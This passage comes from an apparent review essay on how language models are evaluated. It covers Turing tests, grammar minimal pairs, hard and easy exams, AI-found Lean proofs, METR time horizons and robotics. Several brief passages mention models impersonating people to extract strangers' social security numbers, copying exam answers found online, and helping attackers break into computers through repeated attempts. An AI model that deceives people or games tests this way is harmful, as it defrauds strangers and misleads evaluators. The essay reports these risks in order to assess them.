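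Communities also differ in what they find convincing. In an earlier game among rock climbers, a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Success in typed chat may not carry over to speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging spoken dialogues were correct about 73% of the time, while nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%. The choice of judge alone can therefore change the result of a Turing test.

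A pass shows that a model can take a person's place in a short conversation without the other person noticing, which takes more than writing fluent sentences. But the score depends not only on the model's skill but also on the prompt, the judge's questions and the judge's idea of how people write.

### Minimal pairs

Grammar tests don't need a judge. They use the probability that a model gives to a whole sentence, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. However, this probability alone doesn't show whether the sentence is grammatical. A common mistake may appear in print thousands of times, and the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out in 1957 that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical although nobody would have had a reason to write it.

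A minimal pair avoids much of this problem by comparing two sentences that differ only in the point of grammar under test, for example:

- The dogs in my bedroom are asleep.
- The dogs in my bedroom is asleep.

The model passes if it gives the first sentence the higher probability. The two sentences are identical up to "bedroom", so only the words after it affect the comparison. If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.2 and "is" a probability of 0.02, and "asleep" is equally likely after either, then the grammatical sentence is ten times as probable. A program that only counted neighbouring words would probably fail, because "bedroom is" is more common than "bedroom are". Researchers test many pairs for each rule, and a model that guessed would get half of them right.

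In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) explains that researchers can use a base model's probabilities to tell whether a sentence is grammatical, even when the model seems unable to answer that question directly. In Lupyan's preliminary tests, base models could write an implausible sentence on request, such as one about a cat barking at a dog, but struggled to write an ungrammatical or truly meaningless one. Models seem to become able to separate grammar from meaning on request after training on quite small sets of instructions and answers, even when none of them are about grammar.

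Later models do well on both kinds of test. Lupyan and colleagues found GPT-4 better than people at judging whether sentences follow the standard rules of grammar. In an informal experiment, Lupyan also asked adults and GPT-5 to write grammatical sentences with as little meaning as possible. One was "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Other participants' ratings of the adults' and GPT-5's sentences did not reliably differ.

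Passing a minimal pair shows that a model's probabilities follow a particular rule at the point where the grammatical and ungrammatical versions differ. The model needs no knowledge of the things the sentences describe, such as dogs or bedrooms. Nonsense sentences would work as well, and in one respect better, because the model could not rely on similar sentences in its training data.

### Have models learned language?

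Some linguists reject all this evidence. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues call language models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic systems that learn from vast numbers of word strings. They argue that human language comes from a mental system that builds nested structures. Elliot Murphy and colleagues accept that models capture statistical regularities but deny that they represent the basic principles of linguistic structure.

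Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, think that many such objections rest on one mistake they call the "String Statistics Strawman". Chomsky showed that early statistical models, which predicted each word from the few before it, could not describe a human language. Critics apply this conclusion to modern models because they also learn from strings of words. Futrell and Mahowald reply that people learn language from sound but know more than sound patterns, so a system that learns from strings isn't necessarily limited to knowledge of strings.

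Turning a statement into a question shows the difference between a pattern in a string of words and a grammatical structure. "The dog that is barking can swim" becomes "Can the dog that is barking swim?" because the rule moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause, wherever it comes in the sentence. A learner who moved the first auxiliary instead would produce "Is the dog that barking can swim?" Futrell and Mahowald report that in 2018 researchers found networks learning a rule based on word order. In 2025 another group used the same training data with a different, more realistic objective, and its models learned the rule based on structure.

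Murphy and colleagues also tested models directly, asking for a tree diagram of a sentence in the style of one grammatical theory and counting failure as evidence against the models. Lupyan answers that a five-year-old who speaks very well can't draw such a diagram either. In another item, "glart" means both a group of alien creatures and the action of pleasing, and the task is to decide whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were not sure how to answer. When they tried the question on Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the answer Murphy and colleagues had intended and added that the answer might change if the verb didn't take its subject and object as "please" does.

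Lupyan is right that speaking a language doesn't require the ability to analyse it, but some of Lupyan's other evidence is weaker. Lupyan argues that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users can't all have mistaken parroting for competence, but the ELIZA effect shows that many people can make that kind of mistake. Lupyan also cites the Turing test, in which GPT-4.5's success depended on adopting a persona. Minimal pairs are much better evidence, as are the probes and interventions that reveal grammatical structure inside models.

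Futrell and Mahowald make a moderate claim. They accept that models sometimes form wrong internal analyses of sentences, don't always generalise as people do, and are no substitute for linguistic theory. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, goes further by adopting the linguist Witold Mańczak's definition of language as everything that people say and write. On that definition, a system that predicts text well has largely learned language, whereas on Bolhuis and colleagues' definition it would have to share a particular system with the human mind. The choice of definition doesn't change what a model can do with a sentence, and the critics' predictions of failure at such tasks have a poor record.

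### Instructions that go against familiar patterns

A sensible answer to an ordinary question doesn't show how the model produced it, since the words that make sense are usually words that often occur together. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tried to separate what makes sense from what commonly occurs together. They described invented languages whose correct sentences would look very improbable to anyone who knew only how words and letters normally combine. For the open-ended tasks, the prompts gave no examples of correct output.

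The study tested GPT-4o, OLMo-2, a base version of Llama-3, and Qwen3 with and without written reasoning. Each model answered 50 times for each rule. The rules were in three groups.

**Stories.** The researchers listed letter pairs that are very rare in English, such as QJ and VX. One prompt told the model to write an ordinary English story despite the list, and another told it to write a story in a language built from those pairs. Rare pairs typically made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's output after the first prompt and 57% after the second. Seeing the pairs was not enough to make GPT-4o use them. Llama's results did not reliably differ between the two prompts.

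**Double verbs.** Each model had to add an irrelevant verb to every clause and mark it with "-qw", as in "The baker opened sang-qw the door". A second prompt added that the extra verb should feel random and be unrelated in meaning to the first. In every model, the paired verbs became less similar in meaning after the second prompt. The prompt didn't specify which verbs to use, so the models were responding to a description of how the verbs should relate.

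**Translation.** In the hardest task, the model had to translate two sentences into digits and punctuation, following about 17 instructions. The first sentence was "Her mother's cat was happy", and the correct answer is 354075608095! It breaks down as follows:

- 354 is "her": 3 for a pronoun, 5 for female and 4 for possession.
- 0 is the space between words.
- 756 is "mother's": 7 for a parent, 5 for female and 6 for possession.
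- 8 is "cat".
- 95! is "was happy": 9 for "to be", 5 for the past tense and an exclamation mark for a good feeling.

The digit 5 means "female" in two places and "past" in another, so a model must consider the word it belongs to in order to translate it correctly. The prompt spelled the digits out as words, so the model also couldn't copy them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with written reasoning had a median score of 0.65 and occasionally gave exactly the right answer. GPT-4o's median was 0.06, and the medians for OLMo and Llama were 0. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for the answer and found no copy of it.

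Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can form abstractions from the meaning of an instruction. They describe this as proof that such behaviour exists, but they do not call it reasoning or claim that models have human-like understanding. They argue against the view that patterns close to the surface of text, such as which symbols occur together, explain everything a model does. This view is narrower than the one in the original "stochastic parrots" paper.

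The evidence is strong for the best models but weak for the others. All five settings scored higher than random strings on an easier translation task, but its prompt included an example sentence with the same word roots as the answer, so a model could have earned some credit by copying. The digit task removed that help, and two models showed no measurable success on it. One was Llama, the only base model in the study. Zimmerman and colleagues suspect that prediction gave Llama the necessary abstractions but not the means to apply them reliably, though its failure is also consistent with a simpler model.

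Llama's failure also shows that a high benchmark score guarantees little, since the same base model had scored 93% on a set of difficult school science questions.

### Implied meaning

The translation prompts included every rule, but people often leave the important part of a message unsaid. If someone asks whether a new restaurant is good and a friend replies that the chairs are comfortable, the friend probably didn't like the food. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people make such inferences because they assume speakers are trying to be relevant and helpful. The remark about chairs doesn't answer the question, so the listener infers that the friend is avoiding saying something about the food.

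Researchers can turn the exchange into a test item by asking the model what the friend meant and offering several interpretations. A good test also puts the same reply in a different context. If the question was whether an elderly relative could sit through a long dinner there, the remark about chairs means yes. A model that had only learned to treat faint praise as criticism would get one version right and the other wrong. Researchers score the model against people's answers, so the score is less clear when people disagree.

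The story task in the invented-language study comes close to this kind of test. The models were meant to use a list of letter pairs in one prompt and leave the same list alone in the other, and most of them responded to the difference. Longer stretches of conversation may be harder. Zimmerman and colleagues mention forthcoming work in which people found current models deficient in what is plausible to say over such stretches. The San Diego judges noticed something similar. They were often right when they objected to how a witness handled questions, for example by always answering with another question.

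Success on many varied items would show that a model can use context to work out what a speaker meant. The model might still follow an instruction literally when the speaker meant something else, which matters more once it can delete files or spend money.

### What a perfect score would leave open

A model that passed all of these tests would have a command of grammatical structure, could apply stated rules to produce text unlike anything it had read, and could work out unstated meanings. These abilities would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the model only joins familiar phrases together. They would also remove much of the support for inferring "it doesn't understand what the text is about" from "it predicts text".

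The tests would still reveal little about reasoning. The sentences in a minimal pair may differ by a single word, and the judges in San Diego seldom posed a problem to solve. The digit translation is more demanding because the model has to apply many rules at once. But the prompt supplies every rule, and solving an unfamiliar problem usually includes finding out which rules apply.

Nothing happens as a result of the model's answers, either. The model doesn't run a command, discover that it failed and try something else, and a five-minute chat doesn't show whether it could keep to a plan for a day. GPT-4.5 lost most of its games without its persona, but removing the persona would not have made it worse at writing a malicious program.

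Impersonation is the exception, because the Turing test measures it directly. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models", and Bergen points out that many people would like to use bots to get strangers' social security numbers. To do this, a model needs someone to prompt it and a stranger's trust for a few minutes.

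## Tests of logic, mathematics and long digital tasks

Judges in a Turing test fall back on tone and spelling because a typed conversation has no correct answer. Mathematics problems do have correct answers, but even a perfect score proves little if the model saw the problems during training. This can happen because pretraining text includes much of the public web, where people post and discuss test questions and solutions.

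### Keeping the answers out

Researchers call this problem data contamination. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks it happens rather often. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 conference talk, Mitchell adds a subtler worry that Subbarao Kambhampati named "approximate retrieval". Even if a question is not in a model's training data, the data may include so many similar questions that the model can fill in the answer without the general ability the test is meant to measure. Models also use shortcuts. Marcus and two co-authors cite medical tests on which models remained accurate after key inputs were removed, so something else in the questions must have revealed the answers.

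One remedy is to keep questions private, which works only as long as they stay private and prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. A model with web access can also look up answers during the test. A page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, from an online version of the model card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes the company's precautions against this. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model read every transcript for signs of copying, and marked confirmed cases wrong.

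Another remedy is to alter a known problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with letter puzzles on which GPT-3 had matched or beaten people. In one puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver must change pqrs in the same way. The usual answer is pqrt, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. If the puzzle comes with a new alphabet in which u follows s, the answer becomes pqru. Someone who understands the rule can apply it to the new alphabet. People did about as well on such versions as on the originals, while GPT-3 and the later GPT models in the study did much worse.

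A third remedy is to set a problem that nobody has solved, so that the training text cannot contain the answer. Such a problem has no answer key, but in mathematics a computer can check a new proof.

### Humanity's Last Exam

By early 2025 leading models scored over 90% on popular tests of academic knowledge, which left little room to measure improvement. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) set out to build a much harder test. Nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries wrote questions for a share of $500,000 in prizes. The topics include the number of paired tendons that a certain small bone in a hummingbird supports, Biblical Hebrew syllables and advanced algebra. Each question has a short answer that a grader can check but a quick web search won't find.

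Contributors first tried their questions on several leading models, and only questions that the models failed went forward. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Expert reviewers reduced these to a public set of 2,500, and the organisers kept a further set private to detect models that had merely learned the public one.

OpenAI's o1 got the best score on the full exam, 8.0%, while OpenAI's o3-mini got 13.4% of the text-only questions right. The models were also badly overconfident. When Phan and colleagues asked them how sure they were, their stated confidence typically exceeded their accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools.

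The two figures aren't quite comparable. Tools such as web search and code help somewhat, raising Mythos Preview's score from 56.8% to 64.7%. The starting score was also low partly by design, because the organisers had removed questions that the models of the day could answer. A new model of the same general ability, with slightly different gaps in its knowledge, would have scored somewhat higher. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain a rise of 66 points.

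Phan and colleagues said in advance that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. On such a test, someone else has already chosen each question, made sure it has an answer, and stated everything needed to find it.

### Humanity's First Exam

A model that can answer a question about hummingbird tendons may still miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Those in a family need the same skill but differ in details such as names, word order or layout. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, without tools, and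 kept 432 of the questions private.

The same answers were scored in several ways. The ordinary score is the share of individual answers that are correct. A stricter score estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

Suppose a model answers each of the four questions in a family six times and makes one mistake. It has 23 right answers out of 24, or 96%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the question it once got wrong, and only five of them leave out the wrong answer. The family's strict score is therefore 5 ÷ 15, or 33%.

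| Model | Single answer correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models got between 96% and 98% of single answers right and averaged 86% on the strict score. All five scored 100% when one correct answer out of 16 was enough. Kelly and colleagues call this 100% score a ceiling and the strict score a floor. Humanity's Last Exam also measures a ceiling, because its questions are so hard that a right answer shows how far a model's ability extends. Humanity's First Exam tests what a model can be relied on to do every time. A model's ceiling can rise a long way without its floor rising.

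GPT-6.2 Astra got a few questions wrong on nearly every attempt and the rest right. If it had a 2.2% chance of error on every answer, it would get 16 in a row right 70% of the time, but it did so 92% of the time. Models from different companies often got the same question wrong. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but had little trouble with the other three.

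About 73% of wrong answers were mistakes of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. (Another language model sorted the errors, so the figure is approximate, but a second model put it at 72%.) Extra reasoning hardly helped with these. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning, its strict score on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on vision tasks fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model had accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question and missed what had changed. The models of late 2026 therefore still make mistakes on altered problems, but not often.

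Four people answered the first question in each family using only pen and paper. They were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of the four people solved its first question, which raises the human score. They also kept only questions that at least one model had failed, which lowers the models' scores. They didn't ask people the same question repeatedly, so the human floor is unknown. The exam is useful for finding where models fail, but it is a poor measure of how often they fail in everyday use.

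### Proofs of open problems

Open problems are the strongest test of whether a model can go beyond its training text. By early 2026, models had produced correct proofs for a few of the many problems the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro thought these successes changed nothing. They cited Terence Tao and other mathematicians for the view that the models had mainly searched through, recombined and repeatedly tried existing techniques. They added that some Erdős problems remain open because few people have worked on them.

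The view that models only recombine known techniques was reasonable given the evidence at the time. If it is correct, models should do well on neglected problems and fail on famous ones, where specialists have already tried the obvious combinations.

The prediction failed in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is very hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can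 focus, on 18 October. The Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was proved with AI in November. Kelly and colleagues cite a computer-checkable version of the proof dated 20 November.

All three proofs exist in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof states the theorem in precise symbols and derives it step by step, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. The program rejects a proof that contains a gap or a sign error, or that uses a phrase such as "it is easy to see" in place of a derivation. Fluent prose can't hide a mistake from this check, whereas it can sway the judge in a Turing test.

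Even when Lean accepts a proof, someone has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. If a definition accidentally describes an empty set, for example, any claim about every member of the set is trivially true. Someone also has to check that the proof uses no extra assumptions, which Lean can list. Lean's check doesn't show how the model found the proof, how much people helped, or whether the ideas were new, so one has to ask people who know the field.

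Moshkovitz's opinion therefore matters as much as the Lean file. It is one expert's view of one proof, but Moshkovitz is well placed to recognise a familiar technique. Every proof combines steps that mathematicians already accept, so defenders of the recombination view could say that the new construction is also built from known parts. But if recombination includes a construction that specialists had missed for over 20 years, it also includes most human mathematics.

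Felin and Holweg make a more general argument, which Kempt and Lavie discuss, that language models lack experience of the world and so can't form expectations about causes or strictly deduce anything. The proofs also count against this argument, because a Lean proof consists only of strict deduction. The argument may still have some force where causes matter, as in medicine or engineering, but not as a claim about deduction in general.

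An OpenAI model failed on most of the mathematics problems the company gave it. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the company tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and published solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check, which gives readers more reason to trust those papers than the others.

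Anthropic reports that its latest models took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into code that a computer can check. That takes great accuracy over a very long argument, but it is a different achievement from finding a new proof, because people had known the argument since the 1990s.

### The dispute over harder puzzles

Little more than a year before these proofs, researchers were arguing about whether models that write out their reasoning can reason at all. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. To avoid contaminated tests, they used puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 discs need 127,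 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767.

The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although their length limit allowed more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models have not developed a general ability to solve problems.

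*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply by Alex Lawsen with the model Claude Opus as co-author, soon followed. It began as a joke and contained errors of its own, but it made some good points. Some of the river-crossing puzzles that models failed in the Apple study had no solution. The largest Hanoi puzzles needed longer answers than the models could give. At ten tokens a move, 15 discs take about 330,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen asked models for a short program to print the moves, they wrote correct ones.

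The length limit can't explain all the failures, because solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes only about 10,000 tokens. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments. The models could handle river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers when the puzzles had solutions. They still ran into trouble on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work in stages.

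Part of this pattern follows from the scoring, which required every move to be right. A model with a 0.1% chance of error on each move would solve the puzzle with 7 discs 88% of the time, with 10 discs 36% of the time and with 15 discs practically never. Its accuracy would collapse even though its understanding of the puzzle stayed the same. Shojaee and colleagues mistook this unreliability for a limit on the models' ability. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, and that finding remains the best evidence in the paper that something else was going wrong.

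The dispute matters less for an agent that can run code, because it doesn't have to write out the 32,767 moves itself.

### Mitchell's proposals

Both sides in that dispute drew large conclusions from accuracy scores. Mitchell argues that making the field's tests more careful matters more than making them harder, and recommends the methods of psychologists who study babies and animals. Those subjects can't explain themselves either, and observers tend to read human thoughts into them.

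These psychologists learned to look for more mundane explanations. In 1904 a German commission decided that the horse Clever Hans really could do arithmetic. Oscar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions they didn't know the answers to, and Hans failed. In a more recent study, babies watched puppets and preferred one that helped another climb a hill to one that pushed it down. A second team noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helpful scene. When the team moved the bounce to the other scene, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. In 2024 a repeat of the original study across 37 laboratories found no reliable preference for the helper. Mitchell points out that this took 17 years of rival experiments, and that AI researchers seldom run even one follow-up experiment.

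Mitchell also wants researchers to vary the questions, study the errors, publish disappointing results and find out how a system reached its answer. Mitchell's group examined how models reached their answers on a simpler version of ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on ARC. The group asked o3 and two other models to state the rule as well as draw the answer. When the drawing was right, the models gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' rules depended on the arbitrary numbers that the researchers had used to represent the colours.

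A score can also understate a model's ability. When the same models received pictures of the grids, they sometimes gave the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid. Psychologists would call this a failure of performance rather than competence. A baby who doesn't reach for a hidden toy may likewise know that the toy is still there but be unable to plan the reach. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that much of the unreliability of late-2026 models comes from weak vision interfering with sound reasoning.

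Humanity's First Exam already follows some of this advice, since it varies and repeats its questions and sorts the errors. It is still less common to examine how a model reached its answer. In an August 2026 interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell still held that there are no adequate ways to measure machine cognition. The AI-found proofs are a partial exception, because a correct Lean proof of an open problem must include the full derivation, which a model can't produce by guessing a final answer.

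### Measuring the length of tasks

Exam questions take minutes, while a project at work may take days. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and measures a task's length by how long people take to finish it. It then fits a curve to each model's results to estimate its chance of success at each task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

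In August 2025, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted, METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. At 80% success it was only 25 minutes. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the time a person needs, METR's type of curve has the form

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ),

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two figures imply that b is about 0.81, which gives these chances:

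| Time a person needs | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long a model can work without supervision, as people often assume. The model may finish much sooner. The horizon is closer to an upper limit than to a guarantee that the model is reliable on shorter tasks. The same curve, if extended far enough, reaches 99% success only for tasks that take a person about half a minute.

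The exact time horizons are uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR averages the times of people who succeeded and ignores those who failed. Counting the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The speed of progress is more certain, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable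 Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months.

By the middle of 2026 models were becoming too capable for the tasks to measure. In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. In November METR (2026) judged the newer Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. That month METR also published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

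### From test scores to work

Most of the striking results come from tasks where a computer can check the answer. Training by automatic reward also suits these tasks, and is much harder where success is vague or takes months to show. METR's update therefore included work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Mythos 5 had shown a similar weakness in June, when it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task.

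Real work mixes the two kinds of task. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He calculates that at 80% success the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The tasks differ, so the ratios are rough, but a gap that large is a good reason not to use a benchmark horizon to predict what a model will do in an office. The models still shouldn't be dismissed, because they can do hours of skilled work even when they fall well short of their benchmark results.

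How much the unevenness matters depends on the use. A company that lets an agent pay its suppliers needs it to be right every time. If each payment takes 20 steps and the agent gets each step right 97% of the time, it will complete only 54% of payments without a mistake, unless it or someone else catches the errors. Fluent or brilliant work on other tasks gives no assurance against such accidents, because they depend on the agent's worst performance.

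Someone trying to break into a computer needs only one attempt to work. If a model has a 10% chance of finding a working method and each attempt is independent, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. The attacker also doesn't need the model's judgment to recognise a success, because they either get in or they don't. A model's poor performance on its worst attempts therefore offers little protection. The relevant score is how often a model succeeds at least once in many tries, and on that measure the best models do much better than their mistakes with coffee mugs would suggest.

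## Robot trials and the comparison with physical skill

Language models proved several famous conjectures in 2026, but robots still have trouble with housework. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, which researchers call Moravec's paradox, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers or do intelligence tests as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

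Some critics of language models take the paradox as a sign that a system can write and calculate well without being intelligent. Whether they are right depends on why physical tasks are hard for machines and which part of a task a robot fails.

### Why movement might be harder than reasoning

Moravec's explanation was that animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, which has given natural selection time to refine the parts of the brain that do it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". On this view people reason rather badly, so a machine doesn't have to be very good to match them. Walking and catching a ball seem easy only because human brains are so well equipped for them.

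Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, accepts much of this but points out that evolution can't have stored the skills themselves in the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, or about 100 terabytes at one byte each. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes, 250,000 times less. So evolution can only have shaped the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts.

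Erdil adds that a skill's age isn't enough. It must also have made a large difference to survival or reproduction. Communication is old, but being good at it brings little advantage when nobody else is. Perception and movement meet both conditions. They seem easy because nearly everyone does them about equally well, and people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers surpass the rest. Erdil predicted in December 2024 that AI would take over abstract mathematics and software engineering before plumbing, car repair and surgery, and progress since then fits the prediction.

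The roboticist Ken Goldberg gives more weight to a shortage of training data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model. A robot needs video combined with the motor commands that produced each movement. People can record this data by repeatedly steering a robot through a task by remote control, but the largest such collection at the time amounted to about one year.

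Other sources of data are less useful for teaching a robot to handle things. Simulations work well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but they don't reproduce friction and small changes of shape accurately enough for gripping. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people working with their hands, but software can't recover precise finger movements from flat images.

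Comparing walking with handling objects helps separate the effect of a skill's age from that of available data. Animals walked long before any of them had fingers that could hold a cup, so walking should be harder to reproduce if only a skill's age mattered. Robots have made faster progress with walking, as one would expect if data were the main obstacle. Erdil allows for both causes, arguing that automation comes sooner when evolution has refined a skill less and when a machine can learn from far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

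Goldberg's 100,000 years is also how long it would take to fill the gap at the current rate, which depends on how many robots are working. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sorted more than 100 million packages. But sorting packages is much more uniform than housework, so these recordings can't simply substitute for recordings from homes.

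In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox describes a general pattern and argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of four groups: easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines. Across all 400, difficulty for people has no correlation with difficulty for machines. But researchers have little interest in tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hopeless for both, such as predicting share prices. If they leave out those 200 tasks, the correlation among the rest is −1.

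This is a good reason not to use the paradox to predict which task will be automated next, but it doesn't explain away the particular contrast between proofs and housework. Narayanan suggests that AI improves fastest where it can get immediate and accurate feedback, which would help explain the progress in mathematics.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

Supporters of embodied cognition hold that thought depends on perceiving and acting with a body. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks began building machines that only sensed and acted, instead of programs that reasoned about chess or algebra. He thought early researchers had equated intelligence with what highly educated men found challenging, and had overlooked what any small child can do, such as telling a cup from a chair.

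Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a similar test, in which a machine enters a house it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the kitchen, the coffee and a mug, and work out how to use the coffee maker. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has often said that language models are less intelligent than a house cat, because a cat understands how the physical world behaves, remembers it and can plan its actions.

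A coffee test has advantages over a conversation. The machine can't have memorised the kitchen, and it can't pass by sounding friendly. The test also connects words such as "hot" and "mug" to perception, which addresses worries about symbol grounding. But a failure is hard to interpret, since a person with severe arthritis might fail too. LeCun's comparison with cats has a similar problem. A cat moves far better than any language model but can't write a computer program, so ranking the cat higher means deciding in advance that physical skill counts for more.

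Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that current models have general intelligence, reject the idea that it requires a body. In a passage that Daily Nous reproduces, they write that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this didn't make him less intelligent. They conclude that motor skill is separable from general intelligence. Johnson reports that they also use the example of the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently. People can't do this, and nobody considers them less intelligent for it.

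Will Conner objects on Daily Nous that Hawking was an embodied person who pursued his own goals with the help of technology, so he is a poor model for a brain in a vat. Conner also thinks critics care about bodies because a body lets a system get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. They don't require a *human* body, and many of them attribute intelligence to molluscs.

Hawking's case is like that of the men with aphasia who could still calculate. He was about 21 when he learned that he had motor neurone disease, so he had already grown up able to move normally. His later life shows that an adult can keep a powerful mind after losing most movement, but it can't show that someone could develop one without ever moving. The Irish writer Christy Brown is better evidence for that, since he had cerebral palsy from birth and could control little except his left foot. But Brown could see,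 hear and touch, and he lived among people who responded to him.

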